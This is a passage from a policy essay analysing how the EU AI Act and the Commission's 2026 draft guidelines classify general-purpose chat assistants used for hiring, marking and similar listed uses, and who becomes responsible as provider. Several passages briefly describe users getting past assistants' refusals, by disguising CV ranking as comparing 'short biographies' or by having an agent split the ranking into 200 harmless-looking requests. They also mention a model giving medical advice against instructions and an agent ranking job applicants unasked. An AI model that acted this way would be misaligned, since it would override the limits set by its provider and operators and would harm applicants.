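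- **Courts.** UNESCO asked 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal professionals in 96 countries in a survey published in 2024. Some 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT in their work, while only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.
- **Public services.** Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, surveyed 938 British professionals in health, education, social care and the emergency services. Of these, 22% used a generative AI system.

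The managers' answers are the most striking, but they are also the least reliable, partly because Resume Builder has a commercial interest in the subject. A manager who "relies on AI" for a promotion may have asked it to choose between two people or just to tidy the announcement. The surveys of courts and public services do not distinguish between using AI to draft and using it to decide, and the British one contains little about benefits work. All of these figures are at least a year old.

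The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the fourth premise. People use general assistants for work that Annex III lists, most clearly for marking. Nobody has published a reliable count of how often an assistant's answer determined whether someone got a job, a loan or a benefit. Providers are best placed to produce one because they hold the conversations, but they would still need to know what the employer or official did next.

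### How EU lawmakers tried to classify these systems

EU institutions spent more than two years looking for another way to classify general-purpose AI. Their drafts differ mainly in what would make the developer responsible.

| Text | What triggers duties for the developer | Effect of excluding high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | An intended high-risk purpose | No specific rule |
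| Council draft, November 2021 | Nothing, for a general-purpose system as such | No specific rule |
| Council draft, May 2022 | A possible high-risk use | Exemption, if in good faith |
| Council position, December 2022 | A possible high-risk use, once the Commission has adapted the requirements | Exemption, if in good faith |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Development of a foundation model | No exemption |
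| Final Act, 2024 | Intended purpose for systems, and separate rules for general-purpose models | No specific exemption |

The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick attribute the omission to path dependence, since the Commission had kept its White Paper's approach of judging risk by sector and intended use. A model with no predetermined use could not be classified as high-risk under that approach. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* called the result a major loophole for some of the world's most powerful technology companies.

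In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, proposed to make the omission explicit. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would create no duties. Anyone who put such a system into service for a high-risk purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider of a high-risk system. In the hiring example, the employer would have taken on all of a provider's duties for a model whose training data it had never seen. A contributor to the online discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* complained that companies could now avoid assessment for the systems that most needed it. The contributor also saw an advantage in naming the category, because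 lawmakers could then write rules for it alone.

France did so six months later. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), a draft from the French presidency, replaced the Slovenian article with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements on record-keeping and human oversight would not apply, and small and medium-sized companies would be exempt from all of these rules. Where the requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, providers were to read "possible use" instead, so the draft dropped the intended-purpose test for general-purpose systems, the products it suited least.

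Article 4c then restored much of the importance of the provider's statement. A provider would avoid these duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to do this in their terms of use, since the list of high-risk uses was short and specific.

The governments kept the exemption in their common position, which ministers approved on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains the final wording of Article 4c, which has three parts:

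1. The provider must exclude *all* high-risk uses. The French draft had said "any", which left room for argument about a partial exclusion.
2. The exclusion must be in good faith. A provider with "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse cannot rely on it.
3. A provider that detects or learns of misuse must take necessary and proportionate measures against it, with regard to its scale and seriousness. Under the French draft this duty had begun only with "statistically significant trends" of misuse.

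The good-faith condition could have made the exemption either very narrow or very wide. The provider of a chat assistant nearly always has some reason to think that a recruiter may upload CVs, and if that were enough to rule out the exemption, hardly any provider of a general assistant could have used it. If only evidence of actual misuse ruled it out, a company that never looked at how people used its product would have been better placed than one that did. A study such as Anthropic's, which found educators using AI to mark students' work, would have weakened its publisher's claim to the exemption. Regulators and courts would have had to choose between these readings.

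The same position extended the duties to all the requirements for high-risk systems, but these would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in further legislation. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this. The definition still depended on intention, because a general-purpose system was one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or answering questions.

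Industry groups opposed including these systems in the Act at all. In September 2022 BSA (2022), a trade association of business software companies, led ten associations in a statement that the Council's plans would overturn the risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, argued that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act and would cut Europe off from systems that used it in high-risk areas. Boine and Rolnick raise a similar objection about impossibility, but conclude that lawmakers should set the level of safety and companies should release their systems only once they can meet it.

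Critics on the other side objected to the exemption. In April 2023 eight researchers and policy specialists published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), with support from more than 50 organisations and individuals, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The paper called the Council's clause a "dangerous loophole" that would let a developer shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. It compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which seldom tell people effectively how companies use their data. Such a disclaimer would also pass liability to customers who could not inspect or correct the training data, while the developer continued to profit from their use of the model.

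Gebru and colleagues argue persuasively that the developer has the knowledge and the control. Only the developer can find out why a model ranks one group of applicants lower, and every product built on the model may have the same fault. They are less fair to the clause, because they quote its condition about foreseeable misuse but do not discuss the duty to act once misuse comes to light. A disclaimer alone would not have satisfied that duty. Their prediction was reasonable only if we assume that regulators would have read the good-faith condition leniently or failed to enforce it.

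The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's public release. It separated foundation models from general-purpose systems and gave the developers of foundation models their own duties. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output". Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. They would also have had to check their data sources for bias, document the model for the companies building on it and register it in an EU database. These duties would have applied whatever the model's eventual use, even if the developer had excluded a use such as recruitment.

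Boine and Rolnick considered the Parliament's requirements a clear improvement, but doubted that developers could meet them all. For instance, the Parliament wanted appropriate levels of predictability, but nobody can test every prompt in every context. They also worried that under self-assessment the market would favour less careful companies, because a company that honestly reported serious risks might have to delay its product while a rival that found none could sell a similar one immediately.

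*Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (Agence Europe, 2023) reported that in September 2023 the associations again asked negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and spare general-purpose systems strict requirements. The negotiators decided to distinguish between models and systems. A late-2023 note from the Council of the EU proposed very limited duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that posed systemic risks, which would have been identified by the computing power used in training and the number of business users. The final Act keeps separate duties for models, and these do not depend on the uses a provider declares.

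The legislators returned to intended purpose for systems. They dropped Article 4c, and with it the express rule that an exclusion must be in good faith and fails if the provider has sufficient reason to expect misuse. In January 2025, before the high-risk rules applied, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure. He added that these exclusions could be a significant risk for companies that do not track how their staff use AI.

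## When a provider's label counts and when it does not

When EU lawmakers dropped Article 4c, they left the AI Act with no express rule on how a provider could exclude high-risk uses from a general assistant's purpose. The European Commission proposed such a rule in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Most of it is in paragraph 12, which business groups, lawyers and members of the Act's advisory body interpret differently.

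The guidelines will not bind the courts even in their final form, but companies have good reason to follow them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that classifies its system differently needs written reasons to defend its decision. For an assistant built on its provider's own model, the market surveillance authority will usually be the Commission's AI Office.

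### What the draft asks of providers

Paragraph 11 asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use without ambiguity, and to describe each context if they intend the system for several. Paragraph 12 deals with general-purpose systems and others that have more than one purpose. As the European Commission wrote it, the paragraph contains four statements:

- **The default.** Suppose the provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost any context or function, without consistently setting limits or ruling out high-risk uses. Its intended purpose then "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk.
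- **Foreseeability.** The default applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
- **Bare exclusions.** A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's marketing, examples or general pitch caters for those uses in practice or encourages them.
- **Coherence.** The provider should describe any limits clearly, concretely and in the same way across all its materials.

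Under the draft, a provider who advertises an assistant for everything and never mentions hiring has still included hiring as a purpose, along with credit scoring, exam marking and the other listed uses that the assistant can perform. Someone reading Article 3(12) alone might conclude that the provider had not specified hiring. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026) states the draft's reading in its title. In effect, the paragraph creates a presumption that these uses are included, which a provider can displace by limiting the system's use.

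In paragraph 12, the Commission also adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to the documents named in the Act's definition, presumably because it regards them as statements by the provider. This helps a provider whose usage policy prohibits using the system for hiring, since an authority should take the policy into account. It also lets the authority compare the provider's legal terms with its published sales material.

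### Whether the paragraphs are consistent

Other parts of the draft let the provider determine the intended purpose. In paragraph 10, the European Commission treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose by definition. Under paragraph 77, a system is "intended to be used" for something only if the purpose defined by the provider includes it; otherwise, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III. Paragraph 78 requires the provider to make this assessment before sale.

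The default in paragraph 12 fits this scheme fairly well. A company that sells an assistant "for every task at work" has declared a very wide purpose that includes ranking job applicants, so the authority is only relying on the company's own description. The company can also apply the rule before launch, because it has all the documents.

The sentence about foreseeability is harder to reconcile with paragraph 10. If a use could become part of the intended purpose just because it was foreseeable, hardly any use of a general assistant would still count as foreseeable misuse. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry raised this problem in its statement of 20 July 2026 and added that companies cannot define every application in advance, partly because AI systems may adapt after release.

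But "in particular" refers back to the default, so feasibility and foreseeability should matter only when a provider has advertised its system broadly and set no limits. They would then narrow the default. For example, a text-only assistant cannot identify faces in a crowd, so a brochure promising help with "anything" would not make that one of its intended purposes. A recruiter who ranked CVs with the assistant would be using it as intended if the provider had sold it for everything, but misusing it if the provider had consistently excluded hiring. The paragraphs are consistent if authorities read them this way, and the Commission could make that reading certain by replacing "in particular, where" with "only where".

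A provider could still challenge the default in court. In *Snitem*, the Court of Justice required a medical device to have a *specifically* medical purpose. A provider might argue by analogy that "any task" is not a specific claim about hiring, and that the Commission is attributing to the provider an intention found in none of the provider's documents. The analogy is imperfect because the AI Act's definition does not contain the word "specifically", and only the Court can settle whether the argument succeeds.

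### Three providers of the same assistant

Suppose three companies sell chat assistants built on the same model. Each assistant could compare 200 CVs with a job description and name the best five candidates. The companies differ only in what they tell customers and in the limits they build into the assistants.

| Provider | What its materials say | What the assistant does | Likely class under the draft |
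|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose provider | Sells the assistant for all office work and excludes nothing | Ranks the CVs | High-risk |
| Template provider | Excludes hiring in its terms, but advertises hiring templates | Ranks the CVs | High-risk, if the templates serve a listed use |
| Refusing provider | Excludes hiring in its terms, instructions and sales pages | Usually refuses to rank the CVs | Not high-risk |

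The all-purpose provider may never have thought about recruitment, but that does not exempt it from the high-risk requirements, because its materials are broad, it has set no limits, and anyone could foresee that some customers will be recruiters. If it changed nothing, it would have to meet those requirements for hiring and for every other listed use the assistant could serve. Boine and Rolnick doubt that even a willing provider could do this. Rewriting its website and terms would be much cheaper.

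The template provider has the kind of bare exclusion that the Commission rejects. How much its templates count against it depends on what they do. A template called "shortlist your top five applicants" plainly promotes a listed use. One that only compares each CV with a list of required skills is probably no safer, because Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reads the draft's employment chapter as treating analysis and filtering as one high-risk continuum when the analysis may restrict access to jobs. A template for a rejection letter would be much weaker evidence, since someone has already made the decision by then.

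Some providers already exclude high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies, as Bertuzzi reported. If one of them also advertised hiring templates, it would have to withdraw either the exclusion or the templates. Under the draft, the contradiction need not be intentional, so an old customer story about faster shortlisting could undo a carefully written exclusion if the provider left it on its website. A third party's video about ranking CVs with the same product should not have that effect, because paragraph 12 concerns the provider's own presentation.

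Some usage policies might allow a system to be used for hiring as long as a person reviews the result. That condition would not help the template provider either, because human review does not change a system's purpose.

The refusing provider's assistant stays outside the high-risk class under both paragraph 12 and paragraph 77. Some recruiters will get past the refusals, perhaps by removing the job title and asking the assistant to compare "these short biographies". That would be misuse, which is outside the intended purpose, so the assistant's class would not change.

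A provider cannot always limit a system's intended purpose by choosing its customers. Several entries in Annex III cover systems that public authorities use, and the words "on behalf of" extend those entries to private contractors. The European Commission explains that this prevents a provider from avoiding the rules by selling only to contractors that do an authority's work. But an accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on its own behalf, so its system does not become a law-enforcement tool.

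### The objection that purpose has become capability

BSA sets out the software industry's main objection in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, and that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. If providers must prevent all such uses to stay out of the high-risk class, every general-purpose system will be high-risk because of what it can do. In BSA's view, the Commission has replaced a test of purpose with a test of capability and removed the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems. BSA adds that the Commission should not make so large a change through guidance.

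The conclusion does not follow, because paragraph 12 of the draft refers to limiting or excluding uses, not preventing them. The three providers' assistants have the same underlying ability to rank CVs, yet the draft classifies them differently. BSA also summarises the rule as covering any use that is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which omits the condition that the provider must first have presented the system broadly. Its objection is strongest against an authority that ignored that condition or treated every successful workaround as proof that the provider had set no real limit.

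BSA asks the Commission to delete the sentence on foreseeability. This might not achieve what BSA wants, because the default would still apply to any broadly presented system without limits. The deletion could even widen the rule by removing its only reference to what the system can feasibly do.

Two months earlier, BSA's consultation response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), had asked for examples of contract terms and documentation that would limit high-risk uses "consistently". This request is more useful to providers, and it is reasonable because the whole rule depends on that word, which the Commission does not define. BSA also proposed that a system should not be classed as high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and "not specifically developed" for particular high-risk uses. This would be a much weaker condition than requiring the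 provider to exclude those uses, because a provider could truthfully say that it had not developed its assistant for recruitment and still welcome recruiters as users.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas answers the same argument, which he attributes to the large model providers. He represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission technical advice and has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Dantas calls the industry's reading of paragraph 12 a straw man. A capable system becomes high-risk only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the high-risk uses, so a provider can avoid that classification by limiting them.

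Dantas gives providers three honest choices. They can comply for the high-risk parts of the product, treat the whole product as high-risk and comply, or build a version that blocks the high-risk uses. If they think a listed use is not dangerous, they can argue for a change to the list. He gives the example of marking, where he thinks a carefully used model might be fairer to students than the present system. In his view, providers may not sell an unrestricted system and also avoid the duties.

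Dantas is right that the exclusion remains open. But he assumes that a genuine exclusion changes the product, while BSA wants contract terms to count. What happens to a provider not in the table depends on which reading is adopted.

### Whether wording is enough

Suppose a fourth company excludes hiring in its terms, instructions and technical documentation, and offers no hiring templates. Its sales pages show people writing reports and analysing spreadsheets. The company has not changed the model, which will still rank 200 CVs as readily as the all-purpose provider's assistant.

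Under the draft's current wording, this company probably stays outside the high-risk class. The sentence that sets out the default requires the documents to "limit" the system's application, and the sentence on coherence concerns how the provider *describes* its limits. The European Commission does not require the assistant to refuse anything.

An example elsewhere in the draft supports this reading. The European Commission considers a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their accounts. Annex III covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons, and the Commission leaves the system off the list as long as its provider does not intend it to evaluate personal finances. The Commission does not ask whether a bank could enter a person's data, or whether the software would reject them. Admittedly, a tool for reading balance sheets is limited by its design in a way that a chat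 assistant is not.

Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) describes the rule as stricter than this, saying that providers cannot escape high-risk classification through broad disclaimers or generic contractual exclusions. The draft guidelines reject a bare exclusion only where the rest of the provider's presentation promotes the excluded use, although a vague exclusion might also fail because it is not concrete. The law firm advises providers to draft promotional materials, contracts and instructions carefully and to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses. A provider could follow this advice by editing documents, without changing the model.

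The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, describes a similar weakness in the rules on elections. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote. The network's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) argues that requiring intention makes it very hard to classify any election-related system as high-risk, and that even microtargeted political advertising hardly fits the narrow definitions. Paragraph 12 would help against an advertising tool whose provider promised to influence any audience about anything, but it would do little about one whose provider excluded politics in every document while campaigns kept using it.

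Dantas argues that providers could restrict their models as well as edit their documents. ChatGPT has been trained to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, although its training data included enough information to do so, and providers therefore cannot plausibly say that they are unable to block a capability. The example is good evidence that limits are possible but weaker evidence that they are reliable, because users have repeatedly found ways around such refusals. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, models also gave medical advice against explicit instructions, although an instruction at the start of a conversation is a weaker barrier than training.

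Hiring is also harder to block with a filter than bomb-making, because far more people have an innocent reason to upload a CV than to want a working bomb design. A jobseeker may want advice on her CV, and a lecturer may ask for a ranking to show students how bias arises. A filter that blocked every conversation containing a CV would stop them too. A narrower filter could block only conversations that contain several CVs, a job description and a request to choose. It would catch the recruiter in the running example but miss one who assessed the applicants one at a time.

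Providers should therefore have to do more than draft good documents, but they should not have to prevent all excluded use. A workable standard would require reasonable steps that match the provider's stated limits, such as refusing requests that obviously fall outside them and testing whether the refusals work. The 2022 exclusion clause partly met this standard by requiring good faith and action on misuse, but paragraph 12 requires neither. As written, paragraph 12 mainly constrains providers that want to *attract* recruiters. A provider that is content to let recruiters find the assistant on their own can exclude hiring in its documents and lose very little.

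The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry asks for sample wording, positive and negative examples, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information needed to define a system's purpose. It also wants companies that document their systems openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. These measures would help small firms without a legal department. But official sample wording for an exclusion could become the standard disclaimer that Gebru and colleagues warned about, unless the Commission also explains what a provider must do to make the exclusion true.

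### The exemptions for minor tasks

A provider that accepts that its system is intended for hiring may still avoid the high-risk class through the filter in Article 6(3). The European Commission interprets the filter's four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that meets one condition needs no separate assessment of whether it is dangerous and may be exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission reads every condition in light of the general principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

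Several of the draft's examples come from schools, visa offices and benefits agencies. The table applies the Commission's explanations to tasks in hiring.

| Task | Relevant condition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert CVs to one format and file them by vacancy | Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
| Flag incomplete application forms so that staff can return them | Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
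| Label CVs "useful" or "less useful" | None, because this is a value judgement | High-risk |
| Clarify the language of a recruiter's finished assessment | Improvement of completed human work | Exempt if the conclusion stays the same |
| Compare past shortlists with company policy | Detection of patterns in decisions | Exempt unless it evaluates people |
| Give a recruiter the relevant employment law | Preparatory task | Exempt |
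| Recommend five candidates | None, because this evaluates each case | High-risk |

The condition on completed human work covers systems that improve a result, not those that review it. A system may point out a contradiction in a recruiter's notes, but if it proposes a substantially different shortlist, it is no longer improving the recruiter's work. The condition on patterns allows a system a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to reconsider a decision. But the system may only compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and it must give the reviewer enough information to understand any discrepancy.

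Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, which rules out most of the remaining cases. A ranking of applicants normally counts as profiling because it evaluates qualities such as their reliability or likely performance at work. The European Commission applies the rule to the profiling of recruiters as well. In its example, a system that looks for departures from earlier recruitment decisions might otherwise have qualified for the exemption, but it does not because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the interviewers.

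Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. Civil-society groups have criticised other parts of the draft for excluding too much. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe thinks that several exclusions, including those on educational assessment and welfare administration, rest on too narrow a reading of Annex III.

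The filter is of little use to the provider of a general assistant. Formatting CVs may be a procedural task, but an assistant sold for all office work can also recommend candidates, and exempting one task does not exempt the others. The provider would do better to sell the formatting tool as a separate product with its own intended purpose.

A provider that uses the filter must also register the system in a public EU database, which the European Commission encourages customers to consult. Its documentation must cover the system's purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. Market surveillance authorities can reassess the system and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. A provider that excludes hiring altogether does not have to register anything under the filter, so the fourth company would reveal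 less about its assistant than the maker of a harmless CV-formatting tool.

### Splitting a system into exempt parts

The exemptions create another way to avoid the rules. Suppose a vendor divides its recruitment software into four modules and describes each as a narrow procedural task. The first turns CVs into table rows, the second removes duplicates, the third counts years of relevant experience, and the fourth sorts the rows. The recruiter still calls the five people at the top of the table, as she would with an ordinary ranking tool.

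Under paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one and classifies the whole if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The modules cannot then rely on their separate exemptions. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components carry out linked actions towards a goal, if the components together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 76 protects a procedural function that is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of an individual case.

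Paragraph 90 repeats the rule less precisely. A system that performs a narrow procedural task loses the exemption if it belongs either to a complex system whose joint outputs influence a high-risk decision or to "complex interconnected systems", for which the Commission gives agentic AI as an example. The second condition does not mention a high-risk purpose, so read literally, it would remove the exemption from any component of an agentic system, even one that only files documents. The paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, instead of the relevant passage in paragraph 75. Both look like drafting errors, and the Commission could correct them without weakening the rule against splitting.

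BSA objects that these paragraphs would make a company responsible for what its customers build. If a developer sold a low-risk component and another company put it into a hiring tool, the developer would take on high-risk duties because of a decision it neither made nor knew about. BSA would place responsibility on the company that changed the use. It also finds the wording unworkable, because "material influence" could cover an entire business process or platform.

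Part of this fear rests on a misunderstanding of the filter. The filter exempts systems that would otherwise be high-risk because their purpose includes a listed use. A developer that sells a duplicate-finder for documents of every kind, and consistently excludes the listed uses, does not need the exemption and so cannot lose it. A developer that sells the duplicate-finder for recruitment has the most reason to worry. Even then, the Commission treats the combined configuration as the high-risk system, and it would be natural to regard the company that assembled it as the provider. But the draft does not state this, and BSA is right to ask who would be responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

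The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry adds that modern software often combines agents from different vendors with open-source components and fixed rules, so a small firm may not know where one system ends and the next begins. It fears that if the combined system profiles people, every component could become high-risk. It would not presume a system to be high-risk if the system only moves information or coordinates routine work and people make the final decisions. The draft partly supports this view, repeating the Act's explanation that a system has no material influence on a decision if it does not affect the decision's substance. But a person's final approval would not be enough if the agents had already chosen the five names on the recruiter's screen.

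Agents also weaken the technical limits that Dantas recommends. The refusing provider's assistant might recognise a request to rank 200 applicants. An agent built by someone else could send it 200 separate requests, each to extract the years of experience from one document, and then sort the answers with ordinary software. None of the requests would look like hiring, so the assistant could answer them all without breaking its rules. Paragraph 75 allows an authority to look at the whole arrangement, but the provider of the assistant sees only its part.

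### The wait for the final guidelines

When the consultation closed, business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainties and risked including too many systems, as MLex's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* reported. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will take account of the feedback and adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

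No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft the Commission has not yet adopted. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November, but Uuk's account does not mention the guidelines. Paragraph 12 therefore remains as published in May, and nobody outside the Commission knows which objections it will accept.

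At least one passage in the draft needs to change. Paragraph 449 still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older products that can benefit from the grace period, although the draft mentions the omnibus's later start dates. BSA asked the Commission to replace this date with 2 December 2027 for operators of high-risk systems. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry connects the grace period with the dispute over paragraph 12, arguing that a company unsure of its product's original purpose will also struggle to tell whether a later change is large enough to end the product's protection. If the Commission keeps to its timetable, providers of Annex III systems will have about eleven months to settle such questions before the high-risk rules apply.

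## Who is responsible when a user supplies the high-risk purpose

A provider that consistently excludes hiring can keep its chat assistant out of the high-risk class, but recruiters may use the assistant for hiring anyway. Article 25 of the AI Act covers this situation by giving the provider's duties to someone else. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

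- puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk,
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards, or
- changes the intended purpose of a system not previously classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these rules, Article 25(1)(c), can apply without any change to the software, so it could cover an employer that has never written code.

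### Whether a prompt changes the purpose

Suppose an employer licenses a general AI assistant for all its staff, and the provider's terms exclude hiring. A personnel employee pastes in a job description and 200 applications and asks it to rank the applicants. Has she changed the system's intended purpose?

The answer would be fairly clear if the employer had built a tool. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that connects its own recruiting software to a general-purpose system. The software sends the system a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a hiring purpose, even though the system is technically unchanged.

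CERRE is less certain that a deployer becomes a provider when its staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees, but rank the candidates themselves. It has the same doubt about teachers who generate sample solutions with an assistant and mark the exams by hand. If these uses were enough, many deployers would become providers, which CERRE considers hard to reconcile with a proportionate, risk-based law. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared.

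The employee in the example goes further by asking for the ranking itself. Some lawyers would probably say this is enough. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose among the ways an organisation can become a provider without developing anything. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reasons that the user determines the specific use and therefore defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". BSA takes the same view of any high-risk use by a customer. The wording of Article 25 gives them some support, because it expressly mentions deployers and general-purpose systems, and a deployer can give such a system a new purpose by using it differently.

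Under Article 3(12), the provider's intention, not the employee's, determines a system's intended purpose. If every high-risk departure from that purpose changed it, a listed use could rarely count as misuse.

On a middle reading, responsibility would depend on whether the employer has adopted the use. An employee who tries out a ranking one afternoon has misused the assistant, but a department that ranks the applicants for every vacancy this way has given it a new purpose. The weakness is that an employer might try to avoid the provider's duties by never putting the practice in writing, so authorities would have to look at what the department regularly does.

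CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on systems that gradually come to serve a high-risk purpose through the everyday actions of staff. According to CADE, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe similarly notes that general-purpose models may become high-risk in deployment even if the original provider did not intend this, and it wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes the purpose takes on the provider's responsibilities.

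An AI agent may end up serving a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. If an employee tells an agent to deal with her inbox and it sorts the job applications by quality, neither she nor her employer has decided to use it for hiring. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

If the purpose has changed, the employer would normally become the new provider, because the employee uses the assistant under the employer's authority. The original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains the provider of the assistant it supplies to everyone else.

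The original provider's wording affects whether Article 25(1)(c) applies. If the provider has sold the assistant for every office task, hiring would already be part of its intended purpose under the Commission's draft guidelines, and the employer would be an ordinary deployer of a high-risk system. BSA objects that the draft splits responsibility between the original provider and the customer that made the change. But the draft's rule on intended purpose and Article 25(1)(c) need not overlap, because an employer does not change a system's purpose by using it for something its provider already intended.

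### What the employer would have to produce

As the new provider, the employer must meet all the high-risk requirements from December 2027. It can assess its own conformity in hiring, but it needs evidence to do so. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026), who also wrote the CERRE paper, points out that each company in the chain knows things the others do not. A high-risk provider may know the context in which people use its system, while its suppliers may know about coming updates and new risks. The table applies this division of knowledge to the ranking of applicants.

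| Duty | What the employer can contribute | What it needs from the assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The jobs on offer and how recruiters use the ranking | Known limitations and failures |
| Data quality | Information about its own applicants | How the provider chose and checked the training data |
| Technical documentation | Its prompts, settings and hiring procedure | The system's design, version and test methods |
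| Accuracy and robustness | Its recruiters' judgement of sample rankings | Test results, and access for further tests |
| Monitoring after launch | Complaints and mistakes | Notice of changes to the model |

The employer could do some of the testing alone. For example, with only an ordinary account, it could submit the same CV under different names and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking did change, however, the employer could not look for the cause in the training data or correct the model.

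The accuracy requirement is difficult to meet even with the provider's help. Article 15 of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that accuracy presupposes a standard of what is correct, which many tasks given to agents lack, such as allocating limited housing assistance. Recruiters can also reasonably disagree about which five of 200 applicants are best, so the employer would first have to decide what an accurate ranking means.

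Model updates may also require a new conformity assessment. CERRE describes a vendor of recruitment software that replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. A new assessment is required if this counts as a substantial modification, which depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. An employer that has assessed a general assistant might face the same question every few months, without having changed anything itself.

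The assistant's provider may not have all the information either. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for instance, uses OpenAI's GPT models. An employer that licenses such an assistant may have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so the employer would ask the assistant's provider, which would ask the model's developer. But Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between suppliers and the provider of the high-risk system, so the rest of the chain would depend on the companies' own contracts.

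Some of the information is commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts about a product and sharing test results under confidentiality agreements. Suppliers could show the most sensitive material, such as data sourcing or security weaknesses, to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the employer. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for disclosure to either. Even if information were easier to exchange, most employers that only wanted to save an afternoon of reading would do better to buy recruitment software whose provider has already done this work.

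### The original provider's duty to help

The AI Act of 2024 already required the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. It had to make available the necessary information and provide reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The omnibus kept this general duty and, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, added three things that it includes where relevant:

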